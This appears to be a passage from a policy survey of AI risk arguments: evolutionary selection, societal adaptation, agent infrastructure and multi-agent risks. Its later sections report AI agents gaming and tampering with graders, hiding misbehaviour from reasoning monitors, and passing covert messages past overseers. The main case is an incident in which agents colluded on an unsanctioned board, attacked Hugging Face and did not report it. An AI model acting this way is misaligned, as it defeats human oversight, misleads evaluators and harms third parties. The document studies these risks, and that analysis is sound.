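In an appendix, Hendrycks anticipated the point about breeders, arguing that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so artificial selection amounts to natural selection in practice. This is only partly convincing, because competition may force breeders to select for success, but success need not involve hostility to the breeder. Greyhound breeders, for example, compete hard to produce fast racing dogs without producing dogs that attack their trainers.

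A better reply is that breeders can select only for what they notice. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a popular version of the argument, quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which supports Hendrycks's case more than Boudry's. Judges at dog shows rewarded flat faces, and breeders unintentionally produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe. Hendrycks's own example is Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI that could recognise a test might pass it in the same way.

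Boudry answered the worry about competition with examples from other dangerous industries. Flying became safer as airlines competed, because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe, and nuclear power also became very safe. But plane crashes harm the airline's own customers, while an AI's owner may welcome it deceiving a regulator or a competitor on their behalf. Aviation and nuclear power are also heavily regulated, and Boudry himself attributed much of nuclear power's safety record to public fear and strict rules. The examples therefore support Hendrycks's call for regulation at least as much as they support relying on customers to make AI safe.

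Boudry also argued that no government wants an AI that might turn on it. That is true, but a government may still accept that risk, as the race models show. Hendrycks imagined military leaders who expect certain defeat if they refuse to give AI more autonomy and a 10% chance of losing control if they agree, and leaders in that position might well agree.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could evolve a drive to dominate if people lost control of AI reproduction and the systems competed without human supervision. They call this "going feral". This creates a difficulty for Hendrycks, because he uses selfish traits to explain why people lose control, but selection for those traits is strongest after control is lost. He can answer that people might first hand over control for ordinary commercial reasons, as the advertising company did. But then competition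 between human organisations would be the main cause of the loss of control, and evolution would mainly explain why the loss is hard to reverse.

### The argument's place in CAIS's wider case

A few months later, CAIS gave the argument a smaller role in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which divides the dangers into four kinds. Three of them roughly match the categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used in 2019.

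| Part | What goes wrong | Closest earlier category |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon or entrench a regime | Misuse |
| AI race | Competition pushes firms or states to deploy unsafe systems and give up control | Structural risk |
| Organisational risks | A developer's poor safety culture or weak security leads to an accident or a leak | Accident, often with structural causes |
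| Rogue AIs | An AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and they cannot control it | No close match |

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes the evolutionary argument in its part on races, taking much of it directly from Hendrycks's earlier paper. The argument connects this second part to the fourth, on rogue AI, because it explains how a race could produce rogue AI without any developer making an unusual mistake. CAIS's case does not depend on the argument, however, since a terrorist could use a biological weapon even if competition did not select for selfish AI, and a developer could cause an accident even without rivals.

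### Formal models from 2026

Researchers have since built the kind of models Cowen requested. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, studied AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. That amount is the system's fitness. Since an AI may redesign its successor completely, fitness isn't guaranteed to rise and can even fall towards zero. But Harris proved that if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of copies of itself, the population approaches the highest fitness it can reach.

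High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. If an AI can gain fitness by deceiving human evaluators as well as through real ability, selection favours systems that are both able and deceptive. Harris therefore suggested allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgement. His result weakens the objection about breeders, because the humans in his model control reproduction throughout and still end up with deceptive AI. But it depends heavily on the assumption that deception increases fitness. If evaluators catch deceptive systems often enough and cut off their computing power, deception lowers fitness and selection works against it.

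Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, asked when selection would favour AI that helps people even though doing so slows its own spread. They modelled families of AI systems whose members share the same software and infrastructure, so that one failure can disable them all. People then choose which systems to restore. Helping people slightly slows a family's spread in normal times, but makes the family more likely to recover from a failure if people prefer to restore helpful systems.

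In their model, *p* is the chance of a failure in each generation, *c* is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping, and *s* is the probability that people restore a helpful system. They restore an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. The ratio *h* compares the AI family's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it. If people offer no other reward, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

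*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

A result below 0 means that no behaviour is helpful, and a result above 1 means that all behaviour is. One example is a 2% chance of failure with a 5% cost of helping.

| How accurately people target restoration (*s*) | AI's ability to restore itself, relative to people's (*h*) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 95% | 0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 13% |
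| 95% | 0.4 | 0% |
| 75% | 0 | 0% |

Helpfulness disappears when people often restore the wrong systems or when AI can recover well enough without people. The second result supports Hendrycks's claim that favours stop working once AI no longer needs people. General benefits to humanity do not preserve helpfulness either, because unhelpful AI systems share in them without contributing.

Rewards in normal times work much better. Selection favours completely helpful AI if the reward, as a fraction of a system's normal output, is at least *c*/(2*s* − 1). In this example, the minimum is 5.6% when people are 95% accurate and 10% when they are 75% accurate. Cowen's customers could plausibly pay that much if they can tell real help from a good imitation.

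Lo and Zhao doubted that such incentives would last. Judging AI systems takes effort, and everyone benefits from the result, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Heavy penalties can also backfire when people judge badly, because AI systems may then gain more by faking compliance or evading control. Selection may also favour some helpful behaviour, but not enough for humans to survive. AI that cannot restore itself is less dangerous in the model, because if it harms people, it loses the help it needs after failures and shrinks before it can wipe them out.

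The mixed shares in the table assume that each copy acts independently. If all the copies in a family behave alike, the family cannot spread its risk, and selection generally favours either complete helpfulness or none. Copies of one AI model may well behave alike, so an all-or-nothing result is probably more realistic than the shares of 40%, 35% and 13%.

Lo and Zhao also cite evidence that real AI systems can fake compliance. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The second case suggests a weakness in Harris's proposal, because an AI may be able to manipulate an automatic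 grader as well as a human one.

Both cases support Hendrycks's point that people can select only for what they observe. They provide less evidence about the effects of competition between companies, because the pressure in Baker's experiment came from training, which even a developer with no competitors would have to do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes training as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems.

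## 2024: GovAI's case for adapting society to AI that has already spread

Most of Hendrycks's safeguards act on AI systems or on the firms and states that build them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) asked what a society can do once a dangerous capability is already widely available. Two of the paper's five authors worked at GovAI. The paper appeared in May 2024 and was revised in January 2025.

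Bernardi and colleagues borrowed a distinction from climate policy, where a country can cut its emissions or build sea walls against the floods that come anyway. Most proposals for managing advanced AI resembled cutting emissions, because they changed which systems developers build or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues wanted more of what they called societal adaptation, the equivalent of building sea walls. It means reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent.

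The distinction matters for the distribution of power as well as for safety. If the only protection is keeping AI from people who would misuse it, someone must decide who gets access, and Dafoe had accepted in 2018 that safety might require such concentrated authority. A society that could cope with widespread AI would have less need for that authority.

### Why control weakens

In 2020, the computing power to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, a rule that covers every system above a fixed level of capability has to apply to smaller and smaller developers, and perhaps someday to private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues thought this would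 be impractical and undesirable. A rule that covers only the most advanced systems stays manageable, but each year some older systems are no longer supervised.

The research organisation Epoch AI found the same dilemma in laws that use computing power as a threshold. Regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it does little against misuse, because a terrorist attacking a power grid needs a system that is good enough, not necessarily the latest one. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compared this with an imaginary world where nuclear bombs need less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

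Safeguards inside a model can also fail. Some developers leave them out, and users often find wording that gets round them. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Weights also leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta first offered them to researchers. Even safeguards that work can block legitimate uses, since a model that refuses all questions about viruses hinders medical students as well as bioterrorists. But a removable safeguard may still be worth having because, as Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, it can deter casual misusers even if skilled adversaries remove it.

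### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divided the route from a new AI system to serious damage into five steps. One of their examples was spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a company's employees tailored messages to trick them into giving access to its files.

| Step | In the phishing example | How to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that writes convincing messages | Build a model that refuses such requests |
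| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Restrict access and ban abusive customers |
| Use | A criminal uses it to write to staff at an arms manufacturer | **Avoid:** hide staff contact details, threaten punishment |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal reaches secret files | **Defend:** train staff, require a colleague's approval to open such files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | **Remedy:** keep false documents among the real ones |

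Only the last three rows are adaptation. A measure's category depends on where in the chain it takes effect, not on when someone arranges it. Prison sentences count as avoidance, even though they come after a crime, because the threat of prison discourages crime. False documents count as remedy because they help only once the thief has got in, although someone has to put them in place beforehand.

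Bernardi and colleagues then applied the scheme to three larger threats.

| | Election manipulation | Cyberterrorism | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone makes fake recordings of candidates | Terrorists use AI to attack vital infrastructure | Institutions hand more and more decisions to AI |
| Initial harm | Voters believe false things | Power or hospital systems fail | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight |
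| Impact | The result does not reflect voters' wishes | Deaths and economic damage | Harmful decisions, perhaps a catastrophic loss of control |
| Avoid | Criminalise interference, make users prove they are human | Cooperate across borders to catch terrorists, detect intruders early | Limit automation in high-stakes roles until systems prove trustworthy |
| Defend | Verify genuine footage, detect fakes, educate the public | Use AI to find and fix weaknesses, share warnings | Require human approval, audit decisions, protect whistleblowers |
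| Remedy | Investigate openly, rerun the election in extreme cases | Install backup systems, rehearse repairs, compensate victims | Remove harmful AI from its post, share incident reports |

They offered these measures to prompt ideas and did not claim that any would work. The cyberterrorism column is the most convincing, because a hospital's backup generator helps regardless of who attacked or what tools they used. The election measures have more drawbacks. Teaching people that recordings may be fake makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine one, which is known as the liar's dividend. Reruns can also be slow. Berlin did not hold its partial rerun of Germany's 2021 federal election until 2024.

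Loss of control fits the scheme least well. The danger is close to the one Hendrycks described, in which nobody intends harm, so there may be nobody to punish. Limits on automation face the same race dynamic as other precautions. Bernardi and colleagues compared removing an AI from its post to antitrust enforcement, but removal requires an agency that still has authority over the AI and can manage without it. One of their defences is research to make AI do what people want even when people cannot supervise it. This research changes the AI itself, so by their own definitions it counts as development rather than adaptation. Toner also doubted that adaptation would help much against an AI takeover, because humanity has long experience with dangerous new tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

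### The cycle and its weakest step

Bernardi and colleagues described adaptation as a repeating cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks from advanced AI.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the suitable ones into practice and measure how well they work.

Information for the first step can come from developers' reports of their computing use, pre-release tests, usage statistics, and records of incidents, which CLTR has since begun to count. Bernardi and colleagues defined resilience as a society's capacity to carry out the whole cycle.

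Other definitions of resilience are broader. The one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes the ability to resist and absorb shocks. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), an attempt to measure resilience, describes a tension between preserving a system and changing it. GovAI's definition fits change better, as when a town moves uphill after a flood instead of quickly rebuilding its old streets.

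The third step may be the hardest. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI's effects are often less direct than those of cigarettes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested".

### How long defenders have

Toner called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Recent measurements put this buffer at less than a year for many capabilities. Epoch AI found that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. Prices also fall fastest for the most capable systems. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching the highest band of scores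 on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the delay for hacking skills in July 2026. It found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best models with freely downloadable weights were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older on short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so conditions were fairly easy.

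The gap between open and closed models may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI did not predict whether open models would match them. According to The Decoder, a later British and American test found that Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In biology, one gap had nearly closed by August 2025. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Defenders therefore need to estimate the gap separately for each dangerous capability.

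A head start helps only if defenders finish their work before it ends. Commey modelled a developer that gives selected defenders a model first and publishes it later. The probability that a defender deploys protection in time is:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the head start in years, *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, and *λ* is the rate at which adversaries get an equivalent model by another route, such as theft. A rate of 4 a year means an average wait of three months. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need an average of two years, adversaries need an average of three months, and the head start is one year. The probability is then 11%, and even an unlimited head start would barely increase it.

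The same formula can show roughly what AISI's narrower gap means. The table below uses head starts of 8 and 5.5 months, the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, and assumes that adversaries would otherwise need two years on average to get an equivalent. The two-year average and the deployment times are invented.

| Defenders' average deployment time | 8-month head start | 5.5-month head start |
|---|---|---|
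| 3 months | 84% | 78% |
| 1 year | 42% | 33% |
| 2 years | 24% | 18% |

In this example, how quickly defenders adapt matters much more than how much the gap narrows. A software company that updates its products every few weeks may cope even with the shorter head start, while a water company that takes several years to replace its control systems may not cope even with the longer one. Toner suggested lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and modestly delaying their spread, but she conceded that this might not be enough if AI advanced very quickly and several threats arrived at once.

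### Irreversible harm and responsibility

Some harms also cannot be remedied, however much time there is. Compensation cannot bring back the victims of an engineered pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues accepted that some damage could become permanent if nobody stopped it in time, such as job losses that lead to lasting social instability. For these harms, society has to rely on avoidance and defence or, if those are unreliable, on keeping the capability from spreading at all.

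Commey's model partly supports this. If publishing an AI model could cause a large enough irreversible loss, restricting access is better no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes. But if a hostile state already has an equivalent model, restricting access does not take it away and may leave defenders worse equipped.

Bernardi and colleagues worried most that readers would take their argument as a reason to put less effort into controlling AI itself. They wrote that adaptation cannot guarantee safety and that developers should not treat it as permission for risky releases. They also recommended that developers release systems in stages to give society time to adapt. Staged release restricts who can use a system, so their plan for adaptation depends partly on the kind of control it is meant to complement.

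Adaptation could still encourage riskier releases, even if nobody uses it as an excuse. In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, making a technology safer could lead states to deploy it sooner. Better public defences could likewise lead developers to release sooner, because they reduce the harm developers might have to answer for. Bernardi and colleagues wanted governments, philanthropists and private organisations to fund adaptation, but did not propose charging developers according to the risk they create. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) gives a reason for such a charge: the more widely a company's product spreads, the more it exposes society to its risks.

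### Infrastructure for AI agents

GovAI researchers later worked out one kind of adaptation in detail. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in the world, such as comparing products online and buying one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argued that training agents to behave well is not enough, just as roads need traffic lights and speed cameras as well as trained drivers. They proposed shared systems outside the agents to identify them, shape their interactions with others and respond to any harm they cause. The proposals don't cover more diffuse effects such as mass unemployment, where much depends on workers' capacity to adapt.

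Identification for AI agents could work like a car's number plate, which lets the authorities trace the owner without showing every passer-by a name. An agent could also carry certificates, for example to show that a human regularly reviews its actions. Certificates are only as reliable as their issuer. The company TRUSTe, for example, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. Tying agents to people also reduces the anonymity that protects whistleblowers as well as fraudsters.

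Other systems would shape how agents interact. A bank could give agents a separate channel from its human customers and close it if malicious instructions began to spread among them. Agents could also use commitment devices, which make promises enforceable. For example, a third party can hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Chan and colleagues suggested that future agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above a certain capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their rivals did the same. Such commitments would help with the courier firms' problem, but agents might also use them to cooperate at the expense of people outside the agreement.

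When something goes wrong, agents and people could report it, and a rollback system could reverse the action, much as banks cancel fraudulent payments. Physical injuries cannot be rolled back. Rollback also creates a moral hazard, because users who expect someone else to undo their agents' mistakes have less reason to supervise those agents. Chan and colleagues suggested making users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour is still less mature.

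The infrastructure could itself become a source of power. A large developer could shut out competitors by refusing to recognise the identities they issue. A badly designed standard could be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. The internet's system for directing traffic between networks, for example, does not verify the routes that networks announce, so a Pakistani internet provider that tried to block YouTube at home in 2008 accidentally took it offline worldwide. A version that can verify routes exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little by switching before the others do.

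## February 2025: Risks from many AI systems interacting

Infrastructure for AI agents is part of a wider field called cooperative AI. Dafoe and several co-authors named the field in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which they prepared for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They wanted researchers to build AI systems that can cooperate and tools that help groups of people and machines cooperate. They thought cooperation depends on understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments and having institutions that support all this.

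CAIF's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, covers what can go wrong when AI systems interact. This includes unwanted cooperation, whereas in 2020 cooperation was mainly something to encourage. Lewis Hammond and his co-authors defined multi-agent risk as harm that arises from interaction among several AI systems, even if each would be safe alone. They left out dangers that could arise in much the same way from a single system, and so excluded alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the wishes of whoever it works for. They also said very little about the benefits of having many AI systems, such as wider control over the technology.

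### Three kinds of failure

Hammond and colleagues classified failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Agents' goals | What people want from them | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Cooperation | Miscoordination: the agents get in each other's way |
| Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Conflict: the agents miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none |
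| Overlapping or the same | Competition | Collusion: the agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

If two agents' goals are completely opposed, anything one gains the other loses, so they have no cooperation to fail at.

An experiment with simulated drivers shows how miscoordination can happen. The experimenters trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass. They trained another copy on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. A separate AI model described each road scene to both drivers, who then chose a move. The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The high failure rate is not surprising, since the drivers had been taught opposite rules. They also chose from a short list of moves, with none of the sensors or continuous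 steering of a real car. Still, each driver would have done well among drivers trained on the same rules, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become rarer as AI improves, because agents with the same goal can tell each other what they are about to do. It may persist where agents have no time to communicate.

They did not expect better AI to remove conflict, because conflict comes from the agents' goals. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later, which works for the owner only until everyone's assistant does the same. In another set of experiments, Piatti and colleagues gave groups of AI agents a shared resource, such as a lake to fish in. Even the best of the 15 language models they tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

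### Two faithful agents

AI agents can come into conflict even when each one is obedient. Suppose two firms can earn £10 million from a joint project, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate its share. An agent can stay flexible or irrevocably commit to demanding £7 million, and each must choose before learning the other's choice. The invented figures below show the payoffs in millions of pounds, with the first firm's share first.

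| | Second agent stays flexible | Second agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 3, 7 |
| **First agent commits** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both commit, their demands total £14 million and the project collapses. Each agent's best choice depends on what the other does, unlike in the courier firms' game, where speeding was best whatever the rival did. Committing earns £7 million instead of £5 million against a flexible agent, but nothing instead of £3 million against a committed one.

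Let *p* be the probability that the other agent commits. Staying flexible then earns 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p* on average, and committing earns 7(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* = 0.4, so the game is in equilibrium when each agent commits with that probability. Both agents then commit 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and when they do, the firms get nothing even though both wanted a deal. On average each firm earns £4.2 million, less than the £5 million from an equal split.

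Each agent has done as well for its owner as it could, given how the other behaves, so making the agents more loyal would not help. If one agent could see the other's commitment in time, that agent would settle for 3 and the project would be saved. But both agents would then have a reason to commit first, and Hammond and colleagues warn of a "commitment race" in which rivals bind themselves to incompatible demands.

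There may be another solution if both agents are copies of the same AI model. Each could reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so the realistic outcomes are 5 each or nothing. Both would then stay flexible. Some decision theorists defend this kind of reasoning, but relying on it with an agent that only looks similar would be risky.

### When cooperation is the problem

In 2017, German petrol stations began widely adopting software that adjusts prices automatically. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% in markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the software had learned to collude. The evidence is indirect because it consists of higher margins, not a recorded agreement. The lack of one also makes such collusion hard to police, because regulators enforcing competition law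 usually look for people who agreed to fix a price.

AI systems that communicate might also hide their messages. Motwani and colleagues asked one language model to conceal a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. More capable models did better, with GPT-4 succeeding 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 never. Success was more likely when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The experiment measured the models' ability to hide messages, not their inclination, because the researchers had told them to do it. The models are all old now, but none had been trained for the task.

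Collusion between AI systems matters for safety because developers increasingly plan to use AI systems to check other AI systems. These checks depend on the checker not colluding with the system it is checking. Hammond and colleagues found very little research on which of these schemes would withstand collusion.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also described seven mechanisms that can produce these failures. The mechanisms overlap, and the same mechanism can lead to different failures depending on the agents' goals.

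Information asymmetry means that one agent knows something another does not. The owner of a sound used car may be unable to sell it because buyers have no way to check what the owner tells them. An agent can also profit by misleading others. In one simulation, an AI trader trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about the state of the market. Smarter agents will not necessarily solve this problem, since they still have reasons to keep secrets.

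Problems of commitment and trust arise when agents cannot make believable promises or when they can make believable threats. A ransomware gang, for instance, would collect more money if it could prove that it restores victims' files after payment. A firm commitment can also turn a mistake into a disaster. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was meant to deter an attack, but it would have left little chance to correct a false alarm.

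Network effects come from the way agents are connected. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the original article. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of about 6% per rewrite. An editor checking a single version might well accept a loss of that size. Some of the loss was probably harmless, since an article for teenagers can omit details without getting anything wrong.

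Destabilising dynamics occur when agents keep reacting to each other's reactions. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon pushed a biology textbook to $24 million. As an invented example, suppose that one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more. Each rule could make sense for a seller on its own, but together they raise the price by about 24% every full round, and a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. The Amazon case was harmless because nobody had to buy the book. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that fast trading programs had contributed to the crash but had not caused it.

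Vallinder and Hughes ran a small test of Hendrycks's argument about selection pressures. They had AI agents play a repeated game in which each could give up resources to help others, and later generations could inherit the strategies of successful agents. According to Hammond and colleagues, groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time across generations, while groups of GPT-4 and Gemini agents cooperated less. The exact rates are uncertain because the accompanying graph shows the resources agents ended with, not how often they cooperated. There were also only five runs per model. Even so, the result suggests that the selection term in the Price equation need not favour selfishness, and that the agents' initial tendencies affect what evolves.

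Multi-agent security covers attacks made possible by having many agents. Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that had lost its safeguards. Working separately, the models produced insecure code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers divided the task between them, the models produced it 43% of the time. A developer who tested either model alone would have greatly underestimated the danger.

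Agents can also attack the AI systems that supervise them. In an experiment for CAIF's report, researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to trick an AI scorer. They then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible on a scale from 0 to 10, without instructing it to cheat. When the model was told that another AI would do the scoring, it tricked the scorer into awarding 1,000 in about 4% of cases. When told that the scorer was human, it never attempted the trick. Attempts became much more common once the researchers used the AI scorer's scores as a reward in further training.

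The last factor is emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. A termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build. Separate AI tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals might together be able to design a dangerous compound. A group might also act as if it had its own goal. Bots that moderate a social network could shift users' political views, even though each one only filters posts or tries to keep users interested. Hammond and colleagues admitted that this was speculative, and it was the only one of the seven factors for which they had no case study.

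Most of these mechanisms could harm anyone, but some would also change who holds power. People with more or better agents could out-negotiate everyone else, which Hammond and colleagues call agentic inequality. They thought it could grow if AI systems perform better when users pay for more computing power per request. Agents may also come to deal mainly with one another. On one online forum, bots meant to improve the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the human members. The example is trivial, but the same pattern in trade or government would be a step towards gradual disempowerment.

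### The Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI evaluation that Lo and Zhao cited took place in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

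The agents believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never turned on the check the agents were trying to defeat. The agents also divided up the work. One directed several large projects and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

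Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. The main events are therefore better established than the exact counts or the agents' motives.

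The incident fits collusion best of the three failure modes, because the agents cooperated without permission and against the interests of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Very few agents considered telling OpenAI about the cooperation, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

But in CAIF's taxonomy, collusion happens where people want agents to compete, whereas OpenAI wanted these agents to work separately, without competing or cooperating. Their goals are also hard to classify. Each agent had its own task to pass, but some risked failing it by joining experiments to get information for the others. In one exchange that Axios reported, an agent argued that a sacrifice could "save hundreds". Some of the agents that took such risks already expected the scorer to disqualify them, so they were giving up less than it might seem.

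A more serious difficulty is that these agents were not safe alone, since many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found each other. The incident therefore began partly as a failure of alignment, which Hammond and colleagues had deliberately left out. Interaction then made it much worse. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which is close to the example of emergent ability that CAIF lacked in 2025. Bad behaviour also spread between agents. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning that its peers were "doing it".

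There is less evidence that the group had acquired a goal of its own. Agents with impossible tasks already had the same reason to fool the scorer. One of the investigators later published a personal account, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A reader commenting on it suggested a simple explanation, that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help a system that is trying very hard to finish a task.

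In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) argued that a group of individually safe agents is often not safe. The Hugging Face incident is imperfect evidence for this, given how the agents behaved before they met. Better evidence comes from another incident in the article, in which a hacking group got past an AI system's safeguards by dividing a campaign among several agents, much as Jones and colleagues had divided their coding task. CAIF also warned that copies of a model may all go wrong in the same circumstances. The July incident supports that claim more strongly, since many agents responded to an impossible task by trying to cheat.

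### Rules for groups of agents

In September 2026, CAIF published *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo on how to govern interacting AI systems. It came out of a workshop in Paris that CAIF ran with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to CAIF's *When AI Agents Meet*. The memo proposes action in five areas, which CAIF's *New Memo* summarises. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how the proposed action in each area would have applied to the Hugging Face incident.

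| Area | Proposal | Use in the July 2026 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents and registers of models | Small, because one company ran all the agents |
| Evaluate | Test how agents behave together, including whether they collude | Large, because the test assumed that the agents were isolated |
| Monitor | Watch agents continuously and contain them automatically | Large, because the messages continued for days |
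| Report | Report incidents before they grow into wider failures | Moderate, because Hugging Face could have had an earlier warning |
| Incentivise | Use liability, insurance and purchasing standards to reward careful behaviour | Moderate, because it was clear which company was responsible |

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) had already called for tests of interacting agents and for agent IDs in its post *Cooperative AI and Governance*. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven risk factors and treats multi-agent risk as a separate class of hazard, on the grounds that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures.

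Thresholds are difficult to set for groups of AI agents. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is the same whether ten copies are running or ten thousand. A threshold for a group would have to depend on something else, such as how many agents can communicate or how fast they act. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too sharply, and Hammond and colleagues suggested similar pauses for AI systems in safety-critical areas, and possibly limits on how many agents may interact. A pause is easy to trigger when there is one obvious number to watch, such as a share price. The agents in July were exchanging text through a system that OpenAI had provided for installing software, so a monitor would first have had to recognise that they were having a conversation.

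Testing agents together is also harder when they belong to different companies, because developers might have to show each other systems they would prefer to keep secret. Hammond and colleagues suggested that governments could help arrange such tests.

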